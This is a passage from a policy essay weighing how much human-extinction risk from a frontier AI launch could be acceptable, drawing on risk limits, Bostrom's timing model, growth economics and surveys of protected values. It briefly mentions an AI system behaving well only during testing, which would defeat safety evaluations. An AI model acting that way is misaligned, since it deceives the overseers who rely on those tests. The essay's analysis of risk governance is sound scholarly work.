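| Compton's limit | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | the first bomb tests | 24,000 |
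| Russell's limit | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | a year | 8 to 80 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | a year | 8 |
| Airliner standard, scaled up | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | a year | 0.002 |
| Meltdown target, scaled up | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | a year | 0.0004 |
| Radioactive waste standard, scaled up | 10⁻¹⁵ | a year | 0.000008 |
| Monton's de minimis limit | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | one possibility | 0.000004 |
| Waste standard, counting future people | 10⁻²² | a year | less than a trillionth |

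The limits differ by twenty orders of magnitude, but a one-in-ten risk exceeds all of them. A one-in-ten-thousand risk is within Aaronson's limit and right at Buffon's. A single one-in-a-billion risk is within every limit down to the asteroid test but exceeds the stricter ones, so people who disagree about the right limit mostly disagree about very small risks.

### A limit per act, per year or for all time

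A limit on the risk of each act still lets the total risk grow with every act, as in Häggström's series of releases. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity survives *n* releases with probability 0.98ⁿ. That probability falls below 50% at the 35th release and is 13% after a hundred. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach the 35th release in their second year.

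The total risk depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all such systems are lethal and a 98% chance that none are. The first release would then show which is true, and later ones would add nothing to the total. But newer models are more capable than older ones, so surviving the first thirty releases is weak evidence that the next is safe. If each release carries a 2% risk, the total probably lies between 2% and Häggström's figure, and it could be higher if the risk grows with each model.

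A limit on the probability of extinction from each act is therefore a poor way to protect humanity. It also raises the agglomeration problem, since a company can divide one dangerous project into several that each comply.

A yearly limit is better because it can cover every laboratory at once, so nobody gains by dividing a project within the year. But it still allows risk to build up over time. At one in ten thousand a year, the chance of extinction over a thousand years is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The physicists whom Kent criticised overlooked this when they said their experiment would be safe to run for 500 million years. Their bound allowed a risk of one in 50 million per decade, which over 50 million decades would make disaster more likely than not.

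Only a limit for all time avoids the problem completely. Suppose humanity limited the total extinction risk that its projects could ever add to one in a thousand. Each project's risk would count against that allowance. The chance that at least one project causes extinction can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. A laboratory with a one-in-ten-thousand risk would use a tenth of the allowance, one with a one-in-a-billion risk would use a millionth, and a single release with a 2% risk would use twenty times the allowance.

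The drawback is that the allowance can run out. Ten projects at one in ten thousand would use it up, and later generations would have to refuse an eleventh, however valuable. It would never run out if each century used only half of what remained, but by the tenth century the allowance would be about one in a million. That would work if technology kept becoming safer. No institution could enforce such a scheme for a thousand years, though a strict yearly limit approximates it. A limit of one in a billion a year, the lower end of Russell's range, adds up to about one in a thousand over a million years.

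### Whether anyone can show that a risk is so small

Suppose the laboratory publishes a safety report that puts *p* at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report of this kind only gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

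P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

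One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that 0.1% to 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, but two were lost in 135 flights.

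The problem is worse for a frontier AI system, because there is less reason to expect a good outcome if the safety argument fails. Suppose the laboratory's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the system has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone if the argument is flawed. Then *p* is at least one in ten thousand, even if the laboratory reports one in a billion, or zero.

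Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported risk is already tiny, almost any other figure would be higher. This is their answer to a critic who might say that, given the uncertainty, the true risk could just as well be lower. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million. The argument doesn't forbid everything, however. As with the pedestrian on the kerb, dropping a pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it.

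Some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. Lottery companies rely on chances below one in a million because they understand exactly how the draw works. Without that understanding, adding decimal places does not make an estimate more reliable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who put the chance of a disaster in one experiment below 10⁻⁴⁰, and observes that the estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

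A laboratory can strengthen its case with a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Suppose the arguments put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and the risk is one in a thousand if both are flawed. The total risk is then about two in a billion. A claim of one in a billion can therefore be roughly right, but only if more than one argument supports it. Independence is hard to achieve in AI because two safety tests may fail for the same reason, such as a system that behaves well only during testing.

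This affects who bears the burden of proof. Kent advises treating an upper bound on the risk as if it were the actual risk, and asking whether one would still go ahead. A laboratory that can show only that *p* is below one in a hundred should then seek permission for a one-in-a-hundred risk. Kent also wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess it. In the earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended that one group make the case for safety while another looks for flaws in it.

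Developers may reply that nobody can measure *p*, so their critics have no numbers either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned of a disaster before the launch, without any large trials to support them. Decisions about risk often must rely on rough and disputed probabilities, and launching is as much a decision as waiting. The paper also considers the worry that people could block any project by imagining a big enough disaster, but argues that this does not apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

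The burden of proof will sometimes delay a harmless system because nobody can yet show that it is harmless. A critic should therefore have to describe a credible way for the system to cause extinction before the burden applies. It is then fair to place the burden on the laboratory, which knows the system best and can do the research that would lower its estimate of *p*.

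## Weighing extinction risk against longer and richer lives

A laboratory that could establish the value of *p* would still have to show that the benefits were worth the risk. The largest benefit anyone has proposed is that people now alive might escape ageing and death.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He thinks such a launch is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation, and could gain many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that everyone is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and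 reverse ageing.

The paper takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

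(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. This is the break-even formula *B*/(*B* + *L*) again, with a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of only 40.

The cut-off depends on how much life a success would add. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60 remaining, the cut-off would fall to one third. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to two thirds. All three of the laboratory's risks are well below both cut-offs. On this model, a one-in-ten risk is worth taking for about four and a half extra years of life per person, a one-in-ten-thousand risk for a day and a half, and a one-in-a-billion risk for little more than a second.

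Bostrom then considers people who care less about the distant future. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little, and the cut-off falls from 97% to about 44%. With the same discount and a gain of only 20 years, the cut-off would be about 15%.

He also observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Some of his models therefore value each extra year less than the one before, at a rate taken from research in health economics. But his middle setting makes only a modest difference. Without discounting, someone with those preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life. I doubt many people would take that offer either.

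In reply to a critic, Bostrom said that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that the model ignores other important considerations, such as who gains and who loses. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it labels its cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk", so it is partly understandable that readers took them as recommendations.

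### Waiting for a safer system

A patient can also postpone surgery until a better method is available. In Bostrom's model, waiting gives safety researchers more time to reduce *p*, but some of the people who might have benefited die in the meantime. If everyone has a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, the proportion still alive after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/40). Expected years of life are then

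40(1 − *e*^(−*t*/40)) + *e*^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*) × 1,400.

The first part is the time people live before the launch, and the second is what they can expect from the launch itself.

Suppose the laboratory's launch has a one-in-ten risk of causing human extinction, and the laboratory could halve that risk by waiting. The table compares a wait of one year with a wait of five. The last column shows humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, assuming a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

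| Choice | *p* at launch | Expected years of life per person | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 1,260 | 90% |
| Wait one year | 5% | 1,298 | 94.9% |
| Wait five years | 5% | 1,178 | 94.5% |

On Bostrom's assumptions, the laboratory should wait one year but not five. Waiting lowers *p* by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die during a one-year wait and almost 12% during a five-year wait. The longest worthwhile wait is a little over two years. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would accept a delay of about 54 years for the same reduction in risk.

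The verdict on the five-year wait depends on the model's assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. With an average of 40 remaining years, that means 2.5% of people die annually. The real rate is lower because most people die when they are old. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. At roughly that rate, only about 4% of people would die during a five-year wait, and expected years of life would be about 1,280, more than the 1,260 from launching now. The model therefore overstates the harm of short delays about threefold.

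Averages also obscure the fact that different people would benefit from different launch dates. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. With the same numbers, the five-year wait would raise a healthy twenty-year-old's expected years from about 1,260 to 1,330. For someone with a 20% chance of dying each year, even the one-year wait would lower the figure to about 1,090. Bostrom adds that if the worst-off people deserve extra weight, the best launch date is probably even earlier.

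In Bostrom's fuller models, *p* falls steadily instead of once. Suppose it starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In his basic model, the best wait is then eight months. Adding a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after a success is also twice as good, the laboratory should launch immediately, but if extra years have diminishing value as well, it should wait 1.1 years. These changes in preferences move the date by a couple of years at most. The starting risk can matter more, since the best wait in the basic model is more than nine years if *p* starts at 50%.

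Binder's formula for minimising extinction risk alone has almost the same form as Bostrom's. But when safety research reduces *p* at a rate of 5% a year, Binder's planner launches when *p* falls to about 2%, and Bostrom's when it falls to about 32%, because Bostrom's model uses each person's 2.5% yearly risk of death in place of humanity's 0.1% yearly risk of extinction.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if the developer is willing and able to stop at that point.

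### Objections to the surgery comparison

The heart patient has months to live, whereas the average person in Bostrom's model has forty years. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who offers a healthy woman in her thirties an untested operation against ageing, with a one-in-ten chance of killing her. She might agree, but refusing would not be strange. The surgeon would also have to operate on everyone at once, so nobody could learn from the first failures.

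Patients also decide for themselves, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In his view, an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse would baffle most people. Someone might answer that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström replies that he does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes a kind that would impose a 95% risk of death on everyone for the sake of longer lives.

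The surgery comparison can show that an operation might be in a patient's interest, but a surgeon still needs the patient's permission. Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy could therefore be correct without giving the laboratory the right to launch.

Bostrom says in a footnote that *p* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader objected that killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the simple model. Bostrom answered that killing people chosen by lottery may be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the lottery would make people's lives very unequal, which some would think unfair.

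The first answer seems right to many people, but it adds a moral distinction that the model lacks, and someone who accepts that distinction may also object to imposing the laboratory's risk. On the second answer, unequal outcomes make the lottery worse, so a gamble that kills either everyone or nobody oddly looks better than a policy that is certain to leave survivors.

The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend everyone's life and that extinction is the only bad result. A company or government might reserve life extension for a few people, or use the system to dominate everyone else. Some people might suffer fates worse than death. If such outcomes are likely, the 97% figure is too high even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

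### Other routes to a longer life

The surgery comparison is most persuasive if there is no other treatment. Bostrom recognises that better medicine, perhaps developed with less powerful AI, could make a long delay worthwhile. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, launching in 50 years might be sensible. Most people now alive would live to benefit, and they would lose less from the delay than they would now from a ten-year wait.

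Critics complain that Bostrom treats this possibility as a variation on his main model and never estimates how likely it is. If there were a 10% chance that ordinary medicine would soon give everyone the same 1,400 years without any risk of extinction, life expectancy without a superintelligence would be 176 years instead of 40. The simple model's cut-off would then fall only from 97% to 87%. The possibility has a larger effect on the case for waiting. If medicine had already cut the yearly death rate by 90%, the five-year wait in the table would give about 1,318 expected years and would clearly be better than launching now.

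Some critics also suggest cryonics, which means preserving bodies or brains in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still benefit from a later launch. Bostrom thinks current methods may already be good enough but face formidable social obstacles, and almost nobody uses them. Better medicine is the more useful comparison for a laboratory today. A laboratory that aims to cure ageing should explain why it needs a general superintelligence instead of narrower tools that could do some of the same work.

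### Adding future people to the model

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom may say that he is only examining what one moral view implies, but Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations to a later paper that may never appear.

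Bostrom has replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of morality, though it may be part of a more complex one. That is a reasonable defence of studying it. People who hold such a view are not necessarily selfish, since they may care deeply about everyone alive and deny only that we have a duty to create more happy people. But the paper presents the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence, without repeating Bostrom's qualification each time.

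The simple model's result depends heavily on leaving out future people. To include them, let *F* be the value of all later lives, measured in years per person now alive. Launching then has a higher expected value when *p* is below 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives of seventy years each, and those years count as much as present people's, *F* is 87.5 million years. The table shows the results when a year of a future person's life counts for less than a year of a present person's.

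| Weight of a future person's year | Highest *p* at which launching is better |
|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| one ten-thousandth | 13% |
| one thousandth | 1.5% |
| one hundredth | 0.16% |
| the same as a present person's | one in 64,000 |

A one-in-ten risk passes in the first two rows and fails in the others. A one-in-ten-thousand risk fails only in the last row, and a one-in-a-billion risk passes in every row.

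These figures assume that humanity would otherwise survive to have those descendants and that the system would not change their lives. If the system also lengthened the lives of later generations, success would bring a greater benefit. But a safer system launched later could give those generations the same benefit, though it would come too late for many people now alive. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that, when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

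Bostrom has defended his approach by saying that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. Critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The table supports the critics, because even a weight of one thousandth rules out a one-in-ten risk.

Future people can also matter within a person-affecting view, because people alive now care about what happens after they die. Bostrom suggests that the effects of concern for others may roughly cancel out, since old people care about grandchildren who can wait and young people care about grandparents who cannot. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people already alive. Someone who wants humanity to continue for centuries would also lose something important if it ended, and that loss belongs in *L* even if unborn people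 do not count.

### Faster growth and the value of a life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks a similar question about wealth. Jones supposes that each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. To keep the model simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once. Jones says the risk figures are made up for illustration.

The model measures the value of being alive against consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so life becomes relatively more valuable. In the model, they should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk,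 which is ten in this example.

How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. At higher values, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total extinction risk |
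|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, while in the other rows they stop using the AI much earlier. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop once life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so they should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

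Under the same assumptions, the curvature γ greatly affects how much extra wealth would justify a large extinction risk from a single launch, but hardly affects the amount needed for a small risk. To justify a one-in-ten risk, the laboratory's system would have to make everyone permanently about twice as rich if γ is 1, and three times as rich if γ is 2. If γ is 3, even infinite wealth would not be enough. A one-in-ten-thousand risk would be worth taking for about $24 more consumption per person each year in all three cases.

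Jones observes that poor people may be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But the model cannot simply be extended to the whole world, because its formula fails at low levels of consumption. At γ = 2, it gives a negative value to living on less than about $5,700 a year, which wrongly implies that millions of people would be better off dead.

Jones finds that if AI greatly reduces ordinary deaths, large extinction risks can become acceptable even at higher values of γ, which otherwise favor caution. This is because extra consumption soon adds little value, while extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. Bostrom considers the same trade, and it has the same weakness for anyone who thinks that the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

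### A more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and a transformative AI. If the AI shares human goals and keeps them, the economy grows by as much as 30% a year. If it does not, everyone may die. They assume that growth this fast requires AI to take over the main decisions from humans, probably for good. Even their best outcome therefore includes a loss of human control that some people would count as an existential catastrophe.

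With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if γ is 1. At γ = 1.5, which the paper describes as realistic, the limit is only 0.28%. At γ = 2 it is about 0.001%, so the planner would reject a one-in-ten-thousand risk.

Even at γ = 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of everyone's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of extinction from AI. Because the economy grows by 30% a year, this sacrifice is equivalent to reaching each level of wealth only about seven years later. The planner would give up about a quarter of consumption to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction after fifty years.

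The very low limits at higher values of γ result largely from how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of a minimum level at which life has no value, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, people therefore already have more than 99% of the greatest possible well-being, and further growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth more than 430 years of consumption, about seventy times the six years that Jones assumes. The table shows their limits recalculated with Jones's figure and everything else unchanged.

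| γ | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With Jones's value of life, a one-in-ten risk is within the limit at γ = 1.5 but exceeds it at γ = 2. Economic theory therefore does not generally imply the planner's extreme caution. But the revised limits favor the laboratory, because they assume that a successful system would bring 30% growth forever and that everyone would share in it.

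The planner also gives very little weight to distant generations. At γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that it would accept an AI certain to cause extinction, provided extinction came at least 196 years later. With a 3% discount rate, everything that happens after that date counts for about 0.3% of what it would count for today. Someone who thinks people born in two hundred years matter as much as we do would have to reject such an AI, however rich it made everyone in the meantime.

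## What to make of people who refuse to trade human survival at all

Bostrom and the economists assume that a large enough benefit could make up for some chance of extinction. Many people would say that nothing could, not even enormous wealth or a thousand more years of life. They may be mistaken, but anyone judging the question still has to decide how much weight to give their refusal. Psychologists have studied such refusals since the 1990s, mostly by asking about forests, endangered species and human organs.

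### Values that people will not trade

A protected value is one that a person says they will not trade for any amount of another good, especially money. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values come from rules about what people may do, not just from concern about results. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to cut down an ancient forest objects to taking part in the cutting, so the size of the forest may matter little to them. Baron and Spranca found that people who refused to trade a value also tended to ignore quantity, care especially about their own role, and feel morally obliged to protect the value. These people were also more often angry at the thought of a trade and more likely to deny that one was necessary.

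Lim and Baron found the same pattern among 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The students judged twenty actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries, and in 54.5% of their answers said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. When students opposed an action absolutely, 36% said it would be worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50% when they opposed it but would allow it for a great enough benefit. Absolute opponents were also angrier, and 85% of them thought anyone who called the action necessary was just looking out for their own interests, compared with 60% of the others.

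This indifference to quantity may depend partly on how preferences are measured. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, reproduced it with one measure but not with another. Humanity can die out only once, so for the laboratory it matters more whether people who refuse are also indifferent to probability.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied the anger more closely. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and thinks it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a doctor can save only one of two children.

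In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for equipment and salaries. Readers' outrage averaged 1.5 on a seven-point scale when he quickly chose to save the boy, and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys, and long thought made readers less angry, whichever boy he saved.

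People therefore condemned Robert partly for thinking about the taboo trade at all. A laboratory might meet the same reaction if it published a careful estimate of how much extinction risk its profits were worth, while a rival that never made the calculation escaped criticism. That would be bad, because nobody can reduce a danger sensibly without estimating it. Anger at the laboratory's willingness to accept the danger for money would be more reasonable.

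### How refusals soften

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold these values. They asked fifty students about thirteen actions, and in 57% of their answers the students said that no benefit could ever justify the action. When an interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would, the students could do so for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but they changed only about 10% of their original refusals.

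A later experiment had a larger effect when it asked people to think of counterexamples. The proportion of refusals fell from 48% to 34%, while refusals on issues that nobody had challenged stayed at about 46%. Most of the counterexamples traded something for more of the same kind, such as losing one species to save several others. The equivalent for extinction would be the nuclear mission to deflect an asteroid, which adds a small risk of extinction to remove a larger one. Someone might approve of that mission and still refuse to risk human survival for a cure or money.

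Baron and Leshner then varied the probability of harm. They asked 49 people to act as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches and rare fatal allergies to the extinction of wild species, and the benefits ranged from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. The right-hand column covers cases in which the same person also said the wheat would be acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

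| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| one in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| one in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| one in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| one in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Many people who rejected any harm in principle therefore accepted a small chance of it in practice. In more than half of cases in another experiment, people with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single violation. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" and suggest that some people who hold them may treat very low probabilities as zero, which is an informal version of the de minimis rule.

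None of this directly shows what people would accept when human extinction is at stake, which is far worse than the loss of a wild plant. The experiments were also small, and many participants were students. But they suggest that people who say "never" often mean "not at any probability I had in mind", and that someone who refuses a one-in-ten risk of extinction may not have considered a one-in-a-billion risk.

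How a trade-off is described can matter as much as the numbers. Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Ritov and Baron found in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) that some people would sacrifice a protected value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain.

A laboratory that describes its project as a way to earn money proposes a taboo trade-off. If it describes the project as a way to save dying patients, the trade-off becomes tragic. Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same effect. Whether people should change their minds in response depends on how accurate the new description is. The patients are real, so people may have noticed something important that they had overlooked. But they may also have been misled, if most of the gains would go to shareholders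 or if safer research could produce the same cures.

Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people choices about environmental problems and described the outcomes as either gains or losses. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values (values they refuse to trade off) but had no effect on those with strong ones. On this evidence, people who refuse to trade can be more consistent than those who will.

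### What people think about extinction

Surveys about human extinction itself complicate this. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of an American sample considered extinction bad. In a version of Parfit's comparison, they then asked the British public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Among people who ranked the three in that order from best to worst, only 23% saw the greater difference between the deaths of 80% and the deaths of everyone. The rest saw it between no catastrophe and the deaths of 80%.

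Schubert and colleagues changed the question for other groups to find out why. The table shows the proportion who thought the step from 80% to everyone was the greater one.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
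| Survivors' descendants will enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to think first of the victims, and to consider humanity's lost future only when something draws their attention to it. But among people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% thought the last step was the greater one even in the plain version, which had no such reminder.

This makes it harder to interpret a refusal to risk extinction. Someone who refuses because eight billion people would die objects almost as strongly to a project that might kill six billion and leave the rest alive. That person has a protected value about killing, or about mass death, and would gain little from a rule that covered only extinction. Someone who refuses because humanity must continue would also object to the painless sterilisation that Schell imagined. A survey cannot distinguish these two views if its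 only question is whether people would accept a risk of extinction.

People also sound more absolute when they consider extinction alone than when they compare it with other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

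This ranking does not make people who refuse all extinction risk hypocrites. Coleman and colleagues asked how hard society should work to remove dangers, whereas the laboratory would impose one. It is consistent to spend more on hospitals than on asteroid defence and still forbid anyone to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. But the ranking is evidence against the claim that most people give survival lexical priority, because anyone who did would put extinction first.

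### Likelihood, priority and tolerated risk

Several kinds of poll produce a percentage for extinction, and they are easy to confuse. In the most common kind, people estimate how likely extinction is. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average was 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

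*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports much higher figures from a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and Kestin raised objections. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. They had chosen to attend an event about this danger, so they do not represent the public.

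More importantly, nobody asked them what risk they would accept. Someone who puts the chance at 70% might still let a laboratory run a one-in-a-million risk, while someone who puts it at 1% might refuse any risk. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the danger should be a global priority, but that doesn't show how much risk they would accept either.

Coleman and colleagues instead asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These answers don't show that people would tolerate such risks, because someone might want a government to close a laboratory over a one-in-a-thousand risk without wanting it to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare. The median American respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction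 risk, although the median estimate of that risk was only 5%.

The answers were also unstable. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some people how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before it became the top priority. This lowered their median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5% but did not change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. Training people to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change their priorities either.

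Survey questions about policy come closer to measuring how much risk people will tolerate. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts, and found that voters were more likely than experts to want AI development to slow down. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts wanted technology companies to do so. This is useful evidence against letting a laboratory set its own limit on risk, but wanting slower progress is compatible with almost any view about how much risk is acceptable.

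A survey of tolerated risk would have to explain who benefits from the laboratory's offer, what happens if nobody builds the system, and whether *p* is one in ten, one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Different groups should see different values of *p*. If just as many people accept one in ten thousand as one in a billion, their answers reflect an attitude to AI and cannot be used to set a threshold. The order of the questions also matters. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people accepted violations of their protected values 36% of the time if they judged particular risks first, but 18% of the time if they stated their principles first.

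### Whether refusal should bind anyone else

Some people take widespread refusal as evidence of a real moral limit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, criticises cost-benefit analysis for leaving out the possibility that some goods are unique and irreplaceable, and that people are therefore right to forbid certain trades. Human survival is an obvious candidate. On this view, people who refuse to put a price on survival understand what kind of good it is, and methods that require a price are unsuited to valuing it.

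To make this case, a defender would have to show that people are refusing to trade survival itself, and that they still refuse when they consider small probabilities and trades of one extinction risk for another. The experiments only partly support this. Most refusals held when people were asked for counterexamples, but many people dropped theirs when the probability was low enough, and most people seem to think about deaths before the end of humanity.

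Even a refusal that never softens might be mistaken. What people treat as absolute varies from place to place. In Lim and Baron's study, 37% of American students but only 9% of Singaporean students said that banning offensive art should never be allowed, and Singapore's government had banned such art. Both groups may be sincere, but at least one is wrong about what should be absolute. A defender of refusal therefore also needs an argument for treating survival as absolute, and the strongest ones, Schell's and Jonas's, have serious gaps.

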